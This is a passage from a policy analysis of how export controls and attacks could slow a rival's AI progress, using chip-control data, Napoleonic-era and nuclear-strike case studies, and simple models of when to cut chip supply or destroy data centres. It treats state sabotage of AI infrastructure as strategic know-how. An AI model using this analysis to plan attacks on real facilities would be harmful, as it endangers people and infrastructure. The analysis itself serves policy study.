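By the same method, the November rule could put China roughly another three months behind if the country lost all its rented compute, replaced none of it, and the Institute for Progress is right about the rented share. Smuggling would probably replace some of the lost compute. Industry officials told The Wall Street Journal, whose report Mint republished, that some smaller data-centre companies with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to ship their chips to China illegally. The United States had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 to prevent smuggling,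 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026.

A national average also hides how much some companies depend on foreign data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for their largest training runs, because the data centres are so far away. Yet Reuters' sources expected the November rule to delay Z.AI and Moonshot, so rented chips may matter more to these companies than ChinaTalk assumed.

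Chinese developers have complained of chip shortages. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of DeepSeek, saying that his company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because its servers were nearly full. That is weaker evidence, since a sudden rush of customers can fill a company's servers even without export controls.

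### Whether the controls are building a rival chip industry

Critics argue that the controls will speed China up in the long run by forcing it to make its own chips. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese companies had little reason to buy a slower domestic chip with less mature software. Now Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order from Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI-chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and Chinese factories can barely keep up with orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

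The state has also invested close to $100 billion through China's national chip fund, by Egan's estimate. The controls did not cause all of this spending, because Beijing set up the fund in 2014 and had made self-sufficiency in chips a priority long before 2022, but they may have made it more urgent and better directed. American Affairs attributes the current pressure on Chinese makers of chipmaking tools mainly to competition in AI and the need to replace American AI hardware.

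Revenue and investment are poor measures of how much computing power the industry delivers, which is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Huawei's output is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

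Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. David Feith of the Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and notes that Huawei's newest chip still trails Nvidia's H100. He also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Feith and the institute favour tight controls, but Epoch AI's separate estimate is not much higher.

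The controls on equipment explain much of this gap. The Dutch company ASML cannot sell China its most advanced machines for printing circuits, so Chinese factories must use older methods. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) judges that China is many years from making globally competitive AI chips. If the United States had blocked finished chips but not the equipment to make them, Chinese factories could have expanded much faster.

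### DeepSeek and efficiency under shortage

Scarcity might also speed up Chinese AI by forcing developers to find methods that need fewer chips. DeepSeek is the usual example. Its R1 model came out in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's o1. It performed about as well as o1 and used much less compute than comparable Western models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* presents DeepSeek and Huawei as evidence that Chinese firms are hard to slow.

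R1 showed that a company under the controls could stay close to the frontier, but not that the controls made it more efficient. Egan considers R1's efficiency consistent with existing trends. A follower can skip approaches that the leader has already tried, and the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model released four months after another should need about 29% less compute to match it. Any larger saving needs another explanation, possibly distillation from o1.

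R1 is also a poor test of strict controls. DeepSeek says it trained R1's base model on H800s, which the first version of the controls allowed Nvidia to sell in China. The company still had to work around the H800's slow connections, so the shortage probably influenced its engineering. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, finds the same tendency across the industry, with developers accepting lower accuracy in some calculations to gain speed and cut costs. It names tight financing as another cause, as does Chan. A company short of money would economise on compute even if it could buy any chip.

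Efficiency can also make up for only part of a large shortage. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, about five times China's share according to ChinaTalk's figures. To offset a fivefold shortage, Chinese developers would need methods about 19 months ahead of American ones, assuming the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months. They would also have to keep those methods secret. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described how it trained the model, so American developers could use the same ideas on far more chips. Efficiency gains that spread this way speed up AI development worldwide but do little to close the gap.

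### The missing comparison

Measuring how much the controls have slowed China requires knowing how much compute Chinese companies would have bought without them. Nobody can observe that, so it has to be assumed, and the estimated slowdown changes a lot with the assumption. The table is based on the assumptions that the world's total compute is 20 million H100-equivalents with or without the controls, and that China's compute triples each year.

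| China's share of world compute without controls | Compute it would have had, in H100-equivalents | Delay caused by the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 14%, as now | 2.8 million | None |
| 25% | 5 million | About 6 months |
| 33% | 6.7 million | About 9 months |

The top row is possible if a lack of capital would have held Chinese companies back anyway. Liang's remark about money suggests that this was not true of DeepSeek, but his company may be unusual. Better algorithms would shorten the delays, as in the earlier examples, while the November rule could lengthen them. We can't settle this from the lag between Chinese and American models, because distillation and published research affect it too.

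*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures some narrower effects, using supply-chain records to follow American companies after the government restricted sales to one of their Chinese customers. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the restrictions did not cover, so the controls denied China more than the rules required. The suppliers did not find replacements at home or in friendly countries, and together they lost about $130 billion in market value. The cost of denial therefore falls partly on the country that imposes it, and lost sales could leave its companies with less to spend on research.

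Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, used patent citations to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated in each field. Greater separation was associated with more patents in China but lower productivity among Chinese firms. This is a correlation, mostly from before the AI chip controls, but it suggests that more research activity does not necessarily mean faster progress. A company that can no longer buy a component may spend more on research and file more patents only to reproduce what it used to import, so higher research spending after the controls would not by itself show faster progress.

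### Lessons from the Napoleonic blockade

An older case allows a much better comparison. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), the economist Réka Juhász studied what happened to French cotton spinning when Napoleon's wars cut trade with Britain. British mills had mechanised first and could sell yarn more cheaply than French ones. After Napoleon closed the Continent's ports to British goods in 1806, smugglers increasingly brought them in through southern Europe. The route from Britain to northern France, previously a short crossing, became much longer, while the route to the south changed much less.

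The wars thus protected some parts of France from British competition far more than others, for reasons that had nothing to do with how promising their cotton mills were. Juhász found that between 1803 and 1812, mechanised spinning capacity grew more in French departments where the route from London had lengthened more. The difference in growth between departments at the 25th and 75th percentiles of added protection was about as large as the average department's total capacity at the end of the period. Departments that gained more spinning capacity during the wars still had more of it decades later, and had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the century.

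Being cut off can therefore build an industry that survives when trade returns. But China's chipmakers are in a worse position to benefit from protection than French cotton spinners were. French workshops could already build spinning machines, although Britain banned their export, and mills could still get raw cotton, though it was expensive. China's chipmakers cannot buy the best machines, cannot yet build equivalents, and are short of memory.

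Leaks seem to weaken the effect. In the southern departments, where British yarn still arrived easily, local mills had less reason to expand. The American controls gave Huawei little protection at first, because Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in China before April 2025. Beijing has since provided some protection itself by holding up the H200. On ChinaTalk's figures, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would add about a fifth to China's compute. Beijing therefore appears willing to accept slower AI development now in return for a stronger chip industry later.

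This sacrifice may bring little extra output in the short run. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so keeping out foreign chips can't make it produce more until its suppliers have more memory and better equipment. Protection could still help by persuading those suppliers to invest and by getting developers to adapt their software to Chinese chips.

Juhász also measured the growth of spinning but not the effect on weavers, who had to buy more expensive yarn. AI developers are in the weavers' position. Export controls can help Chinese chipmakers while slowing their customers, and they will speed up Chinese AI only once domestic chips become better or more plentiful than the foreign chips China would otherwise have had.

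### How long the shortage can last

That is unlikely to happen before the 2030s. Even if Huawei's output, at most 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, doubled every year relative to Nvidia's, it would not catch up until 2031. China would need longer to make up for the smaller stock of chips it had built by then. Epoch AI is less optimistic, forecasting that Chinese memory production will grow through 2030 but Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's. Other Chinese designers would add to China's total, though they compete for the same scarce memory.

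The shortage could end sooner if Chinese toolmakers have a breakthrough, if Washington relaxes the equipment controls, or if chip sales change. American policy on the H20 and H200 has reversed more than once, and Beijing could release the chips in Hong Kong whenever it decided that supplying its developers mattered more than protecting its chipmakers.

If neither government changes course, the effect of the controls depends on when advanced AI arrives. A Chinese project finishing in 2028 would have to rely heavily on imported, rented or smuggled chips. A project finishing in the mid-2030s might run mostly on domestic chips, made by an industry that the controls had helped to build and that the United States could no longer cut off.

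## What attacks on nuclear programmes did to their pace

Export controls deny a rival new inputs but don't destroy what it already has. Nuclear history is the best evidence of how destruction affects a rival's progress, because states have attacked each other's nuclear programmes since 1942, using commandos, bombs and malware. Some of these attacks delayed the targeted programme by months or years. At least one, Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor, may have brought Iraq closer to a bomb.

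A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which centrifuges produce by concentrating the isotope uranium-235. Both take years to make and need large, specialised plants, so attackers have mostly targeted those plants.

### Heavy water in Norway

German scientists chose heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons, for their wartime reactors. Their only source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which Norwegian resistance fighters attacked with Allied support. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, classes this campaign as preventive, meaning that the Allies wanted to deny Germany the option of a bomb rather than stop one that was nearly finished.

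A raid in February 1943 wrecked the equipment that produced the heavy water, but the plant was working again within months. Later attacks made the loss permanent. Germany gave up on the plant after American bombers hit it that November, and saboteurs then sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock to Germany.

The Allied attacks on Germany's heavy water supply probably did little to delay a German bomb. The German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and most of the later work was reactor research. The attacks did slow that research, which was much less dangerous than the bomb project the Allies feared. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, partly because they lacked heavy water.

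### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, which Saddam Hussein wanted as a step towards a bomb. In April 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores while they were still in France, but the project continued. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had started operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated the delay at up to 15 years.

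Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that the raid caused no substantial delay, partly because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Estimates of how much plutonium it could have produced vary enormously, and the highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid. The last column of the table below assumes that a bomb needs 5 kg of plutonium, the minimum for the most sophisticated designs.

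| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

These rates would have mattered only if Iraq could divert the plutonium without losing its fuel supply, which Reiter considers unlikely. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, sent inspectors as often as every two weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have required extra fuel from France, which could have stopped deliveries.

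After the raid, Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam freed Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Soviet intelligence taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their facilities. Iraq also remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while the new work stayed hidden from them.

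Braut-Hegghammer (2011) finds evidence for both sides in *Revisiting Osirak*. The raid, she finds, triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, her research used material that became available only after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and describes the earlier programme as drifting. A decade after the raid, despite gross inefficiencies, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

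Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which proved too difficult and used up resources that might have gone into a secret plutonium reactor. Reiter answers that Iraq probably planned its secret reactor only because it had lost Osirak, and never got beyond theoretical studies. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraqi scientists had not finished designing a weapon by 1991, which would have delayed a plutonium bomb too.

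The dispute turns on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. Suppose it could have diverted plutonium freely and had enough for a bomb by 1985. Since Jafar expected enough uranium by 1993 or 1994, the raid would have cost Iraq eight or nine years in obtaining the material. Suppose instead that France would have caught the diversion and cut off the fuel, and that Iraq would have turned to secret enrichment in 1986. The raid would then have brought the secret programme forward by about five years. (The dates 1985 and 1986 are illustrative.)

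Reiter's argument about inspection is persuasive, because Iraq needed French fuel and foreign technicians to run the reactor. If he is right, the raid probably sped up Iraq's programme, but not in proportion to its new resources. With nearly 18 times the staff and 25 times the money, the programme still had no bomb after ten years.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. MIRI estimates that it affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A plant that loses 11% of its centrifuges for a year and then replaces them is about 40 days behind on output.

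Natanz was still expanding when the Stuxnet worm struck, and it enriched more uranium in 2010 than in 2009. The worm may therefore have slowed the plant's growth, but it did not reduce annual output. Some scholars think the lost centrifuges mattered because sanctions made it hard to get materials for new ones. Others think the worm may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers could fix.

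A hidden 10% slowdown would set an AI laboratory back 37 days in a year. Even on the view less favourable to Iran, its direct loss looks closer to that than to the six months that Delaney requires of a successful attack.

### Iran since 2020

In July 2020 an explosion at Natanz destroyed a workshop for assembling advanced centrifuges, and in April 2021 sabotage cut power to the plant. Iran blamed Israel for the second attack. Within days it began enriching uranium to 60%, higher than ever before and much closer to the 90% suitable for a weapon. Iran was also negotiating over its programme at the time and may have wanted a bargaining chip, so perhaps the attack only gave it an opportunity to make the change.

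By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of this 60% uranium, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months. Israel then bombed Iranian nuclear sites for 12 days, and the United States joined on 22 June. American analysts afterwards estimated that Iran would need nine to 12 months, according to a Reuters report relayed in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026).

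Based on the midpoints of the two estimated ranges, the strikes added about six months, but the true figure could be anywhere from three to nine. The attack is therefore close to Delaney's threshold, even though it destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known enrichment sites.

Early assessments of the Israeli and U.S. strikes on Iran's nuclear programme differed sharply. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, a classified Defense Intelligence Agency report put the setback at "maybe a few months", while President Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* described massive damage and a significant setback, based on satellite images.

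The strikes could have done massive damage and still delayed Iran only briefly, because the uranium probably survived. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, thinks almost half of the uranium enriched to 60% is still in tunnels at Isfahan, the one target that seems to have escaped serious damage (The National, *Iran's uranium stockpile likely intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says*, 2026). Enriching uranium to 60% is most of the work of reaching weapons grade, so Iran could lose most of its centrifuges and still need only a small number of new ones to finish enriching it. Grossi also told a Swiss newspaper that Iran still had its technical knowledge and could rebuild its centrifuges (The Washington Times, 2025).

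The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and again hit nuclear sites. Two months later, American analysts still estimated that Iran would need nine to 12 months to build a bomb. According to LB.ua, which relayed the same Reuters report, the new campaign had concentrated on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry. Delaying the programme much further might require destroying or removing the enriched uranium.

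The unchanged estimate can also be read more favourably for the attackers. If Iran had worked at full speed since June 2025, it would have been due to finish a bomb at about the time of the Reuters report in May 2026, but analysts evidently thought it was no closer than it had been just after the first strikes. The initial damage accounts for about six months of delay, and Iran then seems to have made no progress for more than ten months.

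The strikes may not have caused all of that delay. American intelligence and the IAEA believe that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, and the estimates are of how fast it could build a bomb if it chose to. If Iran had not intended to build one, the strikes reduced its options without delaying a weapon.

Evidence of rebuilding is mixed. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported that CNN had found repairs at the Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain sites but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild damaged nuclear facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. However, Iran is building a large fortified complex inside a mountain at Behjatabad, midway between Isfahan and the Natanz area. Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex* (2026) reports that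 work began in December 2025 and has gone unusually fast. The Institute for Science and International Security, which analysed images of the site, does not know its purpose and cannot rule out a nuclear one.

Outsiders now know much less about Iran's nuclear programme than they did before the attacks. Inspectors used to visit its facilities almost daily, but Iran has since shut them out of the bombed sites, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The IAEA can no longer verify the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels.

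The IAEA has never visited an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. Iran refuses to readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met.

This makes the newest estimates less reliable than those from before the war. Satellite images can reveal new tunnels and repaired roofs, but a small underground enrichment plant might leave no visible sign. *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026) cites the nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai, who believes the strikes delayed Iran significantly but left it with the resources to rebuild.

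### What decided the outcome

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) summarises the broadest comparison of such attacks. Fuhrmann and Kreps compiled the known strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, along with cases where a state seriously considered a strike but held back. For their 2011 analysis of consequences, they examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, separating peacetime strikes from wartime raids. Peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective because attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were.

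The data include only two peacetime strikes, Israel's attack on Osirak and its 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one known place, so these strikes may have worked better because the targets were easy, more than because they took place in peacetime. Reiter also disputes that the Osirak attack delayed Iraq's programme, and with so few cases, reclassifying one could change the conclusion.

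The table compares the four cases above on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Attack | Stage of the programme | What survived | Did attackers return? | Inspection afterwards | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork, from 1942 | Reactor research | German expertise | Yes, until the plant closed | None before or after | Heavy water lost, but little effect on a bomb |
| Osirak, 1981 | Reactor not yet running | The scientists | Not for ten years | Continued, but missed the secret work | Disputed, probably faster |
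| Stuxnet | Enrichment plant still expanding | Most centrifuges and all expertise | Yes, by other means | Continued | Weeks to months, disputed |
| Iran, 2025 | Enough 60% uranium for up to ten bombs | Expertise and probably the uranium | Yes, in 2026 | Almost none | About six months, then no visible progress |

A programme's stage affects both how quickly the victim of an attack can rebuild and how much it wants to. The Belfer Center's brief suggests that a state just starting out may decide that rebuilding costs too much, especially if foreign suppliers withdraw. A state that can already make its own bomb material recovers faster and may speed up its work. Fuhrmann and Kreps likewise found that the strikes that delayed a bomb came long before the threat was imminent, when an attack is hardest to justify legally.

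Iran is the first real test of the claim about advanced programmes, and the predicted rush to a bomb has not visibly happened. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected that Iran could rebuild fairly quickly because it had the skilled people. Seventeen months after the first strikes, its known enrichment plants still show no sign of repair. The threat of more bombing is a plausible reason, since Iran gains little from repairing a plant that its enemies can destroy again. Iran could also be working at hidden sites.

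Repeated attacks helped at Vemork, a single plant that Germany could not replace, but they are harder to sustain against a state that hides its work. During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft had limited success against Iraq's nuclear programme because planners did not know which facilities existed. Sanctions and intrusive inspections stopped the programme after the war.

Repeated attacks also have political limits. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July American analysts did not expect continued strikes to soften Iran's demands. An attacker whose strikes don't win concessions has to keep bombing, or threatening to, for as long as it wants the delay to last.

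Losing inspections undermines this strategy, because an attacker needs to know what the victim is rebuilding and where. At Osirak, inspectors continued to visit and falsely reassured the outside world. In Iran, inspectors have almost no access, which at least makes the uncertainty obvious.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Iran's delay was short because it had already done most of the enrichment work and the enriched uranium survived. An AI developer has yet to receive most of the compute it will need, so a one-off attack on its data centres can also fall short. To cause a longer delay, attackers would have to find the uranium in Iran's case and stop the supply of chips in the AI developer's.

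Trained weights and enriched uranium both store the results of past work in something small enough to move. But a developer can keep spare copies of its weights as well as hide them, while Iran could only hide its uranium and would have to start enriching again if the stock were destroyed.

Expertise survives attacks on both nuclear and AI programmes, but AI expertise is more widely spread. Saddam Hussein depended on a few physicists, and Israel's intelligence service may have killed several people working for him. Thousands of people at competing AI companies understand how to train a large model. Killing or driving away a few researchers would probably slow one laboratory without depriving the country of that knowledge.

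Supplier withdrawal may be the nuclear lesson that applies best to AI. France refused to rebuild the Osirak reactor, and Iraq could not build an equivalent itself. AI also depends on a few suppliers, but American export controls already restrict what they sell to China, so an attack on Chinese AI could not make them withdraw again. An attack on American AI would not make them withdraw unless it hit the suppliers themselves.

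Replacing ordinary data-centre hardware takes much less time than any recovery in the nuclear cases. Iraq took nine years after losing its reactor to get one centrifuge working, while the country in the earlier example makes up for losing 90% of its chips in about seven months. Yet a short delay can matter more in AI. Six months was a small part of Iran's decades-long nuclear effort, but it is close to Wildeford's estimate of the entire American lead over China.

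Saddam could multiply his programme's budget because it had started small. Spending on AI infrastructure is already so high that no government could multiply it by 25. But a government could respond to an attack by centralising the compute that private companies already own. Iraq had no equivalent stock to draw on, so an AI project might speed up much sooner than Iraq's did.

Private ownership also makes a Stuxnet-like attack harder to repeat across a country. Natanz ran large numbers of similar machines in one plant, and the worm still missed most of them. MIRI notes that AI hardware differs in design and belongs to many organisations. A single company's training cluster is more uniform, so malware might spread further there.

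No inspectorate watches AI laboratories as the IAEA watched Iran, but foreign governments can test products, read papers and follow hiring, and the largest data centres are easy to see from above. An attack could end much of this openness. The victim would probably disperse its sites and publish less, much as Iraq moved its nuclear work out of view. Barnett and Scher worry that using threats of sabotage to slow AI would be stable only while states could see each other's projects clearly. They think visibility is probably high now because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

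A state can also choose to stop its nuclear programme short of building a weapon. Iran could enrich uranium for years without deciding to build one, and a pause cost it little commercially. AI developers sell each improvement and would lose customers if they paused. The ten months in which Iran apparently made no progress are therefore a poor guide to what an American or Chinese AI company would do after an attack.

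The most important difference is that none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Israel could bomb Iraq, and the United States and Israel could strike Iran again, without risking nuclear retaliation from the country they attacked. According to the Belfer Center's brief, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but did not. The longest delays in the strike model require repeated strikes, and the United States and China could now both retaliate against a second or third round.

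## Why the date of an attack changes its effect

An attack on the supply of new chips does the most damage when the victim still lacks most of the compute it needs. That may be years before the victim reaches a dangerous capability, and nobody can prove then that the danger is real. By the time there is proof, the victim has installed most of the chips, and an attacker has to destroy them on site. Attackers of nuclear programmes faced a similar problem, since the strikes that delayed a bomb came long before the threat was imminent.

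### Early and late attacks on chip supply

Suppose again that a country's compute triples every year, and that an attack permanently ends the supply of new chips but leaves existing ones alone. If the attack comes T years before the country would have reached some milestone, then on the planned date the country has

share of planned compute = 1 / 3^T

An attack two years ahead leaves the country with one ninth of the compute it expected, compared with about three quarters for an attack three months ahead.

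The country can still reach the milestone if better algorithms make up for the missing chips. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing 3.5-fold a year whatever happens to the hardware, then

delay = T × log 3 / log 3.5, or about 0.88 × T

Attacking a month earlier therefore adds nearly a month of delay. Destroying existing chips, by contrast, causes more delay when the attack comes late, because new deliveries have less time to make up the loss. The table compares the two kinds of attack under the same assumptions.

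| Time before the milestone | Planned compute left if new supply ends | Delay from ending new supply | Delay from destroying 90% of existing chips once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 11% | 21 months | Under 1 month |
| 12 months | 33% | 10.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 58% | 5 months | 2.7 months |
| 3 months | 76% | 2.6 months | 3.5 months |

An attacker who had to choose between ending the supply of new chips and destroying existing ones would gain more time by ending supply until a little under four months before the milestone, and by destroying existing chips after that. In practice, a late attack on supply would gain less time than the table shows, because chips that had already left the factory would still arrive.

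An attack can also come too early. The table's figures are for a permanent loss of supply, but a damaged chip plant takes three to five years to replace. A victim whose milestone is ten years away has time to rebuild the plants and find other suppliers, and it may end up less dependent on its original suppliers.

The strike model produces the same pattern with more realistic inputs. An attack on the supply chain is most useful while AI is still immature, and its effect levels off at about the time the first evidence of very powerful systems appears. An attacker who needs an emergency delay after that has to attack data centres instead. Striking early also means there are fewer targets to hit. According to the analysis behind the model, fewer than ten or so plants make or package the most advanced AI chips, while the number of data centres in a country grows every year.

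### A blockade of Taiwan

The date matters most for Taiwan, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, mainly supplies American firms. China could cut off much of the American supply by blockading Taiwan, without attacking a data centre in the United States. But as described earlier, a blockade could backfire if it prompted the US government to centralise compute.

Whether an attack would backfire depends on how much longer the leading American laboratory needs. In the earlier worked case, centralisation immediately gave the leader 5.7 times its previous research compute. If no new chips arrived, the leader would stay ahead of its original compute plan for about 19 months, because planned compute triples every year and would take that long to grow 5.7-fold. If a tenth of deliveries still got through, it would stay ahead for 27 months.

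A blockade that began within about a year and a half of superintelligence could therefore bring it forward, if Washington centralised compute at once. To cause a delay, China would have to act earlier, when the evidence that might justify the risk of war would be weaker.

### Why states are likely to wait

In the strike model, China would attack American compute only if it believed three things. The first is that the United States is clearly on the verge of superintelligence, which China would probably learn from spies. The second is that the United States would use superintelligence to overpower it, for example by defeating its nuclear deterrent. The third is that the likely retaliation would be bearable. China could hardly have good grounds for the first belief until late in the race, and without it the other two give little reason to attack.

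Beijing may not be watching for that moment yet. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, outsiders can't easily tell whether Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders think AGI is near. The article argues that faster progress in American laboratories, continued chip controls and harsher rhetoric could make them reconsider, and that they might then look for ways to slow American AI.

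American preparations are also at an early stage. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes wants Washington to start deciding what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive action against Chinese AI. His CNAS report does not try to judge whether or when AGI will arrive, although the value of an attack depends on that date.

States will act early when the action is easy enough to justify. The United States began restricting AI chip sales to China in 2022, without having to show that a Chinese project was close to superintelligence. An embargo needs much less justification than a bombing, so the chip supply is the one target that governments have been willing to go after years in advance. Embargoes are far more useful to the United States than to China, which has no similar control over the chips that American companies buy.

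### What a month is worth during a recursion

If AI systems take over AI research, a short delay late in the race could matter more than a long one today. At the growth rates used above, effective compute rises about tenfold a year, so a project that loses a month has about 18% less than planned. Redwood Research's median guess for the year after full automation is equivalent to a tenfold rise every two months. At that pace, losing a month would leave a project with 68% less than planned, about the same shortfall as losing six months at the current rate.

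Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a more extreme possibility, that AI could do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. A developer delayed by a month would then lose the equivalent of ten months of research at today's speed in the first case, or ten years in the second.

An early attack delays a project as much as a late one if its effect lasts, because a project that starts recursive self-improvement a month late stays a month behind throughout. A late attack does more only when the victim would have had time to repair the damage from an early one, such as a one-off loss of existing chips.

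The damage needed to draw level rises quickly, though. Suppose two countries have the same effective compute when one of them begins a recursion, and ignore the other's slower progress. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold every two months, its rival would have to destroy the following share of the leader's chips to bring it back to level terms:

share to destroy = 1 − 10^(−m/2), where m is the number of months since the recursion began

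That is 68% after one month, 90% after two, 99% after four and 99.9% after six. By the fourth month, even a successful attack on nearly every large data centre would probably be too late. The attacker would have to notice the recursion, decide what to do and act before then.

### How long a recursion would last

Whether a rival could respond in time is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. They attribute a much shorter estimate, days to weeks, to David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM. In the critique, MIRI more cautiously says that some people find it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, and that waiting for one leaves little margin for error in any case.

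Suppose a rival's spies need three weeks to notice a recursion, and its government needs three more to confirm the report and decide what to do. A recursion that lasted four weeks would be over before the government decided. One that lasted two months would leave less than three weeks for an attack to have any effect, and one that lasted a year would leave more than ten months. The range "months to years" therefore includes both cases where a late attack is barely possible and cases where it is fairly easy.

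Nobody has observed a recursion, so estimates of how long one would take rest on arguments about what would limit it. Large training runs take weeks or months (Meta's record of faults in the Llama 3 run covers 54 days of training), so a recursion that needed several in succession could not finish in days. However, *The Closing Window* suggests that models able to automate AI research could improve algorithms rapidly just by running, without a new large training run. Months looks like the better guess while progress still depends on big experiments, but an attacker who relied on having months could be wrong.

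A recursion might also have no clear beginning. AI systems already help human researchers, and *The Closing Window* describes AI companies in 2026 as racing to automate the rest of the work. MIRI expects AI's help to increase smoothly. If it does, a rival will see a long series of small improvements, none of which looks like a reason to start a war.

### Knowing when the moment has come

An attacker that waits has to know how far its rival has progressed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could know this reliably. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

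His main objection is that chips, compute and data centres, the easiest things to watch, may be poor guides to progress. New algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data could matter as much and would be much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, apparently because American intelligence had given no warning of what the company had achieved. A secret military project would be harder to follow than R1, which was a public product from a company that publishes its methods.

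A country can overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is about to pull ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first. Monitoring is also difficult because there are many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some spread over several sites. Lax security makes those laboratories easier for China to monitor, but the close ties between leading Chinese firms and their government make monitoring harder for the United States.

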